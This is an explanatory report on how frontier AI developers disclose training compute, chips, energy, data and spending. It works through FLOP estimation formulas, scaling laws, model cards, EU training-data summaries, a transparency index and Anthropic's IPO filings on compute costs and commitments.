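# What Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Compute, Chips, Data and Energy

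## What are training compute, chips and power, and how are they connected?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, build them by using specialised chips to run an enormous number of calculations on large collections of text and other data. These calculations are called compute and are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

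Developers pay for chips, which draw electrical power and run for weeks or months to perform the computation, measured in FLOP, that trains a model on data. Fairly simple arithmetic connects spending, chips, power, compute and data, so a figure for one puts limits on the others. This matters because developers have published far less about individual models since OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, and outsiders often have only a power figure or a stock-market filing to start from.

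### From money to chips

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly Nvidia's, though Google has its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a GPU from 2022) that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million. This is an outside estimate by a nonprofit research institute, based partly on power figures that OpenAI had published.

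The amount of compute an AI laboratory uses can differ greatly from the amount that it or its parent company owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory own huge fleets of chips, but part of each fleet serves other products or outside customers, so the laboratory's share can be much smaller than the whole fleet.

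Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, with money the customer has not yet spent. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. Anthropic (2026) also announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, which it expects to start coming online in 2027.

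Some computing contracts commit the buyer to less than their full value. SpaceX's share-offering prospectus, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, describes a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, or about $45 billion over the full term. Either side may leave on 90 days' notice, however, so at any given time Anthropic is committed to paying only about $4 billion.

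The same chips can also be counted more than once. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, of which roughly $35 billion pays for TPU systems that Anthropic then leases. One set of chips can appear as a supplier's sales, a lender's loan and a tenant's commitment, so adding the three together would overstate the total.

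### From chips to power

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia's datasheet, so 1,000 of them need 0.7 megawatts for the chips alone. Servers also contain ordinary processors, storage and network equipment. Epoch AI accounts for these by multiplying chip power by 1.82, which brings the total to about 1.3 megawatts of what the industry calls IT power. Cooling and electrical losses make total facility power 20–50% higher than IT power in the 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, so 1,000 H100s would need between 1.5 and 1.9 megawatts. A megawatt figure for a whole site can therefore be more than twice the figure for its chips.

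Power capacity is the electrical power that a set of data centres can draw at one moment, in megawatts or gigawatts. Energy use is the electricity they consume over a period, in watt-hours. Converting between the two requires the average load, which is below capacity because chips sit idle at times and equipment needs maintenance. Epoch AI gives a typical average of 60–80% of capacity. A one-gigawatt site running at 70% would use about 6 terawatt-hours in a year.

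As chips improve, each gigawatt also supports more computing. OpenAI reports that its power capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over the same two years.

### From power and time to FLOP

Once the chips are running, the number of operations they perform is a matter of multiplication:

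**Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

A chip's peak speed is its theoretical maximum, about 989 trillion FLOP per second for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It never reaches 100%, because chips wait for data to move through memory and for earlier steps of the calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a usual range of 20–60% for language models.

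The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate the training compute of one small language model, whose developer had reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. That figure already combines the number of chips with the time, so the Commission multiplied it by the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is the weakest part of such estimates, but the peak speed can also be wrong. The H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk because the figure assumes a technique that sets half the parameters to zero. Using that figure for an ordinary training run would double the estimate.

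### From FLOP and data to a trained model

A language model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split their training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Anyone can download the finished parameters of an open-weight model, so the number of parameters is public, but everything about the training may still be unknown.

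This process gives a route to the compute total that involves no chips at all:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying by each parameter once and adding the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, bringing the total to 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

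GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.14 × 10^23 from the same calculation, using the slightly more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. OpenAI trained the model on older Nvidia chips, but the thousand H100s from the power example, at 40% utilisation, could do it in a little over nine days. If they drew 1.5 megawatts throughout, they would use about 330 megawatt-hours.

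The formula is an approximation that leaves out part of the attention mechanism, through which a model relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that this part accounts for less than 10% of total compute for models of GPT-3's generation. The formula has remained reasonably accurate since. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6% between the short formula (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) and a detailed count (4.06 × 10^25 FLOP).

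Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters on any given token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. Training tokens are the tokens processed during training, and their number can be very different from the size of the dataset. GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes over its copy of Wikipedia but covered less than half of its filtered web text. The Commission's guidelines include a more extreme case, a model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total.

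The two formulas use different inputs, so one can be used to check the other. Erben and colleagues report that the results typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses.

Neither formula specifies which computation to include in the total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the common convention of counting the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. This is the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce the released model. R&D compute is much broader and also includes experiments, data generation and failed runs. The European Commission's guidelines fall between the two. They count the FLOP used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards, but exclude exploratory experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them.

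Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, whether for customers or inside the company. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. At that rate, GPT-3 would have to process about 900 billion tokens before its inference compute matched that of its final training run. That is not much for a popular product, and it is one reason why a company's training compute cannot be inferred from its chip count. Using reported figures, Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference.

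### Scaling laws and scaling trends

Developers have been willing to pay for ever larger training runs partly because the results seemed predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. This error, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as models grow, by about 5% with each doubling of the number of parameters when size is the only bottleneck.

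The best-known formula came two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted this equation to the results:

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The researchers estimated A, B, E, α and β from the training runs.

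The equation's main use was to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Compute is about 6ND, so at a fixed budget a model with twice the parameters can be trained on only half the tokens, and the total penalty is smallest somewhere between the extremes. The two exponents were close, so parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for a tenfold increase in budget. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the earlier experiments' use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short training look less effective than it is. They tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times the parameters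 and was trained with the same amount of compute.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is now mostly of historical interest. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the equation's predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew between the runs used to fit it and the runs being predicted. Predicting loss also falls short of predicting what a model will be able to do.

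A scaling trend is the observed growth over time in training compute and in the capabilities that accompany it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, as developers have used more and better chips and run training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times GPT-3's total.

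A scaling law could still hold after the trend stopped, for instance if investors would not pay for the next step. Companies could also keep spending on larger runs after the loss stopped falling as the formula predicts. Part of the trend looks hard to sustain. Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027.

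### Who uses these figures

Forecasters extrapolate from the trends. Epoch AI, for example, projects how many models will pass various compute thresholds by 2030, based on assumptions about investment in the largest training run. Grid planners need to know where and when power will be needed. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), from the electricity industry research institute EPRI, covers the growth in power demand from frontier training and the capacity of American AI data centres. Investors want to know whether revenue will ever justify the spending, with AI capital expenditure approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

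Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times GPT-3's total. Erben and colleagues defend the choice as practical because a developer can estimate training compute before release, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it singles out the companies with the most resources. They concede that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on techniques beyond the initial training on text.

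Researchers want training compute figures so they can distinguish gains due to more compute from gains due to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of around three each year, with a range from two to six. Researchers measure this progress by comparing how much compute it took to train models of similar ability.

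## What do developers publish about the compute and data behind a named model?

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's training almost fully. Brown and colleagues gave the totals for compute, parameters and tokens, and listed five datasets with the share of the training text that came from each. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60%, pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22%, and English Wikipedia made up 3%. The rest came from two collections of books, which the researchers called Books1 and Books2 and never identified further.

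OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains almost no information about the model's compute or data. OpenAI described the training text as "publicly available data (such as internet data)" plus data licensed from other companies, and said most of it ended in September 2021. The company declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Developers of the leading closed models, which customers can use but not download, have mostly done the same since.

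### What current model cards contain

A new frontier model usually comes with a system card or model card, which describes the model and the developer's safety tests. These documents can be very long, but they say little about training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It runs to more than 200 pages, with less than one page on training data and methods. Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material generated by other AI models). It gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The passage does not include a FLOP total, parameter count, token count, chip type or training time.

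Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two months later, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the new versions as upgrades, which leaves open whether Anthropic trained a model from scratch or continued training the old one. If it continued training the old one, a compute total would have to include the earlier run. On its Transparency Hub, a website with shorter summaries, Anthropic (2026) describes the data for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in almost the same words. The main difference is that the mix for Opus and Haiku includes user data, while the mix for Sonnet "may" include it.

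The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about data, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information. Most of the rest of the section explains in general terms how reasoning models learn.

OpenAI told reporters a little more. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, its largest training run so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* adds that Nvidia's chief executive said the hardware was Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. The article's text gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, which cannot be right. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so OpenAI would have needed 7.2 million GPUs, several times the whole fleet that Epoch AI estimated for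 the company in December 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's training run "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs."

A chip count without a training time still leaves the compute very uncertain. A Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of roughly 2,500 trillion FLOP per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, 100,000 of them would perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If all of them ran throughout, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in one month and about 10^27 in four. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is between these totals, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's statement is therefore not enough to determine whether Astra's training run used more or less compute than Grok 4's, which xAI completed more than a year earlier.

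Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on model training. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google described a mixture-of-experts model trained on its own TPUs but gave no count of parameters, tokens or chips. When xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it named its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster but didn't disclose how long the training run lasted or how many chips it used.

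### Open-weight models

The short formula estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. An open-weight model's parameter count is public, so only the token count has to come from the developer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published both token and hardware figures in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 time, excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 Maverick lists 17 billion active parameters, about 22 trillion tokens and 2.38 million hours of H100 time. Because Meta published both token and hardware figures, readers can check them against each other. Applied to the parameters and tokens, the short formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. H100s running at full speed for the listed hours would perform 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the implied utilisation is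 around 26%, which is low but within the usual range.

Other developers publish only some of the figures. Moonshot AI reported 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and named the type of chip, but gave no chip-hours. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, but neither chips nor hours. Both token counts are enough for a reasonable estimate of the compute used in the main training phase. Mistral announced in December 2025 that it had trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. Anyone can download the model's parameters, but neither formula works without a training time or token count.

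OpenAI published a compute figure of 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. It has published nothing comparable for its flagship models.

The table below compares these models. A dash means the developer did not give the figure in the documents discussed here. The token range for GPT-6 Astra comes from a separate data summary that OpenAI published under EU law.

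| Model | FLOP | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Hardware | Training time | Data sources | Latest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 175 billion | 300 billion | Nvidia V100s | — | Five datasets, with shares | 2019 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | — | — | — | — | — | Broad categories | Mostly September 2021 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | — | — | More than 10 trillion | More than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | — | Broad categories, Common Crawl | August 2026 |
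| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | — | — | — | — | — | Broad categories | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | — | — | — | Google TPUs | — | Broad categories | January 2025 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | — | — | — | 200,000-GPU cluster | — | Broad categories | November 2024 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | — | 400 billion (17 billion) | About 22 trillion | Nvidia H100s | 2.38 million chip-hours | Broad categories | August 2024 |
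| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | — | 117 billion (5 billion) | "Trillions" | Nvidia H100s | 2.1 million chip-hours | Broad categories | June 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | — | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 2.788 million chip-hours | Broad categories | — |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | — | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | Nvidia H800s | — | Broad categories | — |
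| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | — | 235 billion (22 billion) | About 36 trillion | — | — | Broad categories | — |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | — | 675 billion (41 billion) | — | 3,000 Nvidia H200s | — | — | — |

GPT-3, from 2020, is the only model in the table with a published FLOP total. In 2024, Meta also published a total for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it did not publish one for Llama 4.

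### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored developers' disclosures since 2023. The latest edition of their index is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025). "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model that can serve many uses, which covers every model in the table. They assessed 13 companies against 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could publish about its flagship model or its practices. Companies earn a point for each indicator on which their disclosure is specific enough.

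Twenty of the indicators concern training data, including the five largest sources of each kind of data, the size of the dataset and its mix of languages. Another nine concern compute, including the hardware and computation used to develop the model, the energy use and environmental impact, and how the company allocates its compute.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, slightly above the first edition's 37. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most opaque about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. The middle group (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 36. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place at 14.

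The highest scores therefore went to companies that were not competing to train the largest models, and one of the lowest went to the developer of the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. In 2024 AI21 reported using 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its flagship model, about twice GPT-3's total and roughly one eight-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A year later AI21, too, had stopped disclosing its training compute, along with its energy use and emissions.

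The drop of 17 points probably overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, so a company could lose points while publishing the same information. The 2025 edition also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would be about 49, so they account for around half of the fall. The 2024 average also included five companies that the 2025 edition did not score.

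Scores also depend on whether companies participate. In 2024, companies wrote their own reports for the index, and each disclosed information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74% to 30%. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to gather the information themselves, using an AI agent to help them search. A low score can mean that a company refuses to disclose something or that it did not spend time on the questionnaire.

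Neither explanation fits Meta well. It prepared a report in both years and still lost 29 points, while Google lost six and Amazon lost two under the same new indicators. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and now have the two lowest.

Developers that release a model's parameters may still disclose little else. The five open-weight developers scored about 50 on average and the other eight about 35, but IBM and AI21 account for the difference. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

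### Comparisons without a baseline

Some developers that do not publish FLOP totals offer comparisons. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that xAI had completed the initial training of Grok 3 with ten times more compute than Grok 2. The following month xAI's launch post claimed "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". The two claims use different baselines. xAI had published no total for Grok 2, and it did not name the state-of-the-art models, most of whose developers had published no totals either. A reader who wants a FLOP figure for Grok 3 therefore has to multiply an outside estimate for an earlier model by ten, which also multiplies any error in that estimate by ten.

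In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss using a scaling law fitted to smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was accurate, and the report's graph is good evidence that loss followed a smooth curve over that range. However, the graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so nobody outside the company can place the curve on a scale of FLOP or compare it with another developer's.

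Comparisons have become harder to interpret since developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and reinforces the attempts that score well. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it reported "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute in this phase. OpenAI did not publish the phase's earlier share of total compute, so the effect on the total is unclear. A tenfold increase would raise the total by only 9% if reinforcement learning had been 1% of the earlier model's compute, but would multiply it by 5.5 if it had been half.

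Rankings give even less information. OpenAI's claim that Astra was its largest training run means that it used more compute than any earlier OpenAI model, but the last flagship for which the company published a total was GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Strictly, the claim guarantees only that Astra used more than that. The 100,000 GPUs in the earlier example would perform that much computation in less than an hour.

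Even when a developer names a baseline, readers need to know which compute the developer counted. Axios reports that OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Running those supervisors takes inference compute, which a developer could reasonably include in the training run's total or leave out. The choice would affect a comparison with an older model that had no such supervisors.

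### What descriptions of training data leave out

The number of tokens processed is the only fact about data that the short formula uses. Yet developers' descriptions of their data consist almost entirely of sources and rarely include the quantity. The GPT-4 report and many later cards use the phrase "publicly available data", which describes only who can access the material and could refer to one trillion tokens or fifty trillion.

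In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of the data behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Slightly more information is now available, because EU law requires a public summary that follows a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, follow the template.

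Developers tick one of three boxes on the form for the amount of text, and both companies ticked the highest, "more than 10 trillion tokens". The middle box covers one billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range, and the top box has no upper limit. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, a sibling of Maverick, but a model with 11 trillion would fall into the same box. The blogger Maynard collected a number of these summaries and found that they show whether a model is multimodal or text-only much more clearly than whether its dataset is large or small.

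OpenAI also reported more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Converting these figures into token counts would require knowing how OpenAI processed the data. According to the summary, it used some of the audio and video as transcripts or captions, which take far fewer tokens than the recordings would.

The boxes refer to the size of the dataset rather than the number of tokens processed. Neither summary gives a figure for how often data was repeated, so "more than 10 trillion" does not set a firm minimum for the token count in the short formula.

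Developers also repeat training material in different words. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used a language model to rewrite high-quality text in different styles. In one experiment, training ten times on the same Wikipedia text gave 24% accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave 29%. The rewritten versions count as new tokens, so two developers with equal token counts may have started from very different amounts of original writing.

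Asked about synthetic data, OpenAI said it had generated some with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, among other models. Anthropic listed only kinds of model, such as "large language models". Neither company says what proportion of its training data is synthetic. Alibaba gives a rough figure for Qwen3, saying it used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of the 36 trillion training tokens.

The short formula treats a synthetic token like any other, but the share of synthetic tokens matters when the total is supposed to include the compute used to produce the data. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so a token from a model ten times the size of the one in training takes over three times as much compute to generate as to train on. Generating samples that the developer then discards adds to the total. Two models with identical final training runs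 could therefore have needed quite different amounts of R&D compute.

In its summary, OpenAI mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" as sources of synthetic data but doesn't name them. A company that trains on a third-party model's outputs never includes that model's training compute in its own disclosures. Compute can also be left out when both models belong to the same company. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly to imitate a much larger model called Behemoth, but the 2.38 million chip-hours on Maverick's model card do not include Behemoth's training. No developer could accurately report how much AI-generated text is in its crawled data. OpenAI's crawled data runs to May 2026, so it presumably includes a good deal of text that people produced with models from OpenAI and its competitors and then posted online.

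The template has no box for the tokens a model generates during reinforcement learning. Anthropic counts "prompts and preference data" from that phase as part of its training text, but the model's answers to those prompts can be far longer than the prompts. For a model with extensive reinforcement learning, even an exact dataset size would not account for all of the computation.

Cutoff dates are among the few precise facts that developers still publish, but they give only limited evidence about training time. OpenAI collected some of Astra's data as late as 6 August 2026 and put the model on the European market on 3 September, so at least one stage of training was still taking in new material four weeks before release. The cutoff date doesn't show when the run began, and the last data may have gone into a short final stage long after most of the computation was done. OpenAI also gives the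 collection period for its web crawl as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015, so the early part must refer to the age of the pages or to someone else's crawl.

The summaries add some information about sources. Anthropic discloses that part of the text for Claude Opus 5 came from physical texts it had acquired, which the phrase "publicly available information" would not suggest. Both companies name Common Crawl. Otherwise, they mostly list categories, such as scientific repositories, document-sharing sites and technical documentation, without saying how much came from each. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave most of the summaries the lab had found by August a C for transparency because they were generally not detailed enough to act on.

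## What do company filings show about spending on compute and chips?

Developers do not have to disclose a model's cost in its model card, but a company that sells shares to the public must explain how it spends its money. In the United States, it must first file a registration statement called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. An S-1 contains audited accounts, explains the company's largest costs and describes contracts that commit it to large payments. Investors can sue if the filing contains a false statement or omits something important, so an AI developer would almost certainly have to discuss compute, which is usually its largest cost.

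SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, filed its S-1 in May 2026 and listed its shares in June. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, published its S-1 on 26 October and amended it in November. Its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company must publish every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI has not published an S-1, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked.

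Companies write these filings for investors, so nearly all the figures are in dollars. The filings are still the most detailed statements that either Anthropic or SpaceX has made about compute.

### What Anthropic has spent

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure costs as a single figure. These costs were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The table below gives the quarters with both revenue and cost available. "About" marks figures calculated from the growth rates, ratios and half-year totals in the filings.

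| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $376 million | About $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| April–June 2025 | About $0.8 billion | About $1.4 billion | About $1.80 |
| January–March 2026 | About $4.7 billion | About $3.3 billion | About $0.70 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | Just under $0.60 |

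Parekh (2026), in *AI*, highlights the fall from $2.51 to 48 cents. Over those five quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew about thirtyfold while its spending on compute grew about sixfold, so the fall is not a sign that its models became cheaper to train or run. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports Anthropic's explanation that revenue outgrew the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance.

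The ratio then rose again. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributes the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, plus $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic states that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

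Spending is an unreliable measure of compute because prices vary with contract length. Anthropic's compute bill rose by almost 80% in one quarter, but the amount of computing probably rose by less, since about half the bill was for short-term compute, which costs more than compute under a long contract. Anthropic does not publish the size of the premium. If short-term compute cost twice as much, the $5.0 billion spent on it would have bought only what $2.5 billion buys under a long contract.

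*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, tracks the same costs over a longer period. It estimates that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, less than it now spends in two weeks. Growth over several years is less sensitive to one expensive quarter, but it is still measured in dollars, and computing capacity can grow faster than spending when newer chips offer more computing for the same price.

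Parekh reports that about $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 came from notes that convert into Anthropic shares, so the loss has very little to do with compute. The accounting value of the notes rose with the company's valuation, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it had paid nobody. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million.

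### Does Anthropic separate training from inference?

Anthropic's S-1 partly breaks down its compute spending for the first half of 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), most of the money went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving Claude customers. Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.5 billion on R&D compute in those six months and less than $3 billion on serving customers.

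R&D compute covers much more than the final training run. It includes some inference, such as when a model writes synthetic data or attempts thousands of problems during reinforcement learning. A reader can conclude that Anthropic spends more on developing models than on selling them, but can't work out what the final training run of any Claude model cost.

Epoch AI found a roughly even split between R&D and inference for OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic appears to lean more towards R&D, though the figures cover different periods. The share of spending may also differ from the share of computing, for instance if Anthropic serves customers on cheaper chips than it uses for research.

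### What Anthropic has agreed to spend

The costs above are for compute that Anthropic has already used, and its compute commitments for future years are many times larger. The table combines figures from the October S-1 with the amended figures of 2 November.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Owed regardless of use |
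| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Owed regardless of use |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Owed regardless of use |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom (leased TPU systems) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Lease payments |
| Further TPU capacity | $125–150 billion (October estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, pricing and deployment |

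Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the firmest. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. It cannot end them because it uses less capacity than planned. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up the three contracts' minimum commitments and notes that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. If a supplier finishes a data centre late, the payments should also start later.

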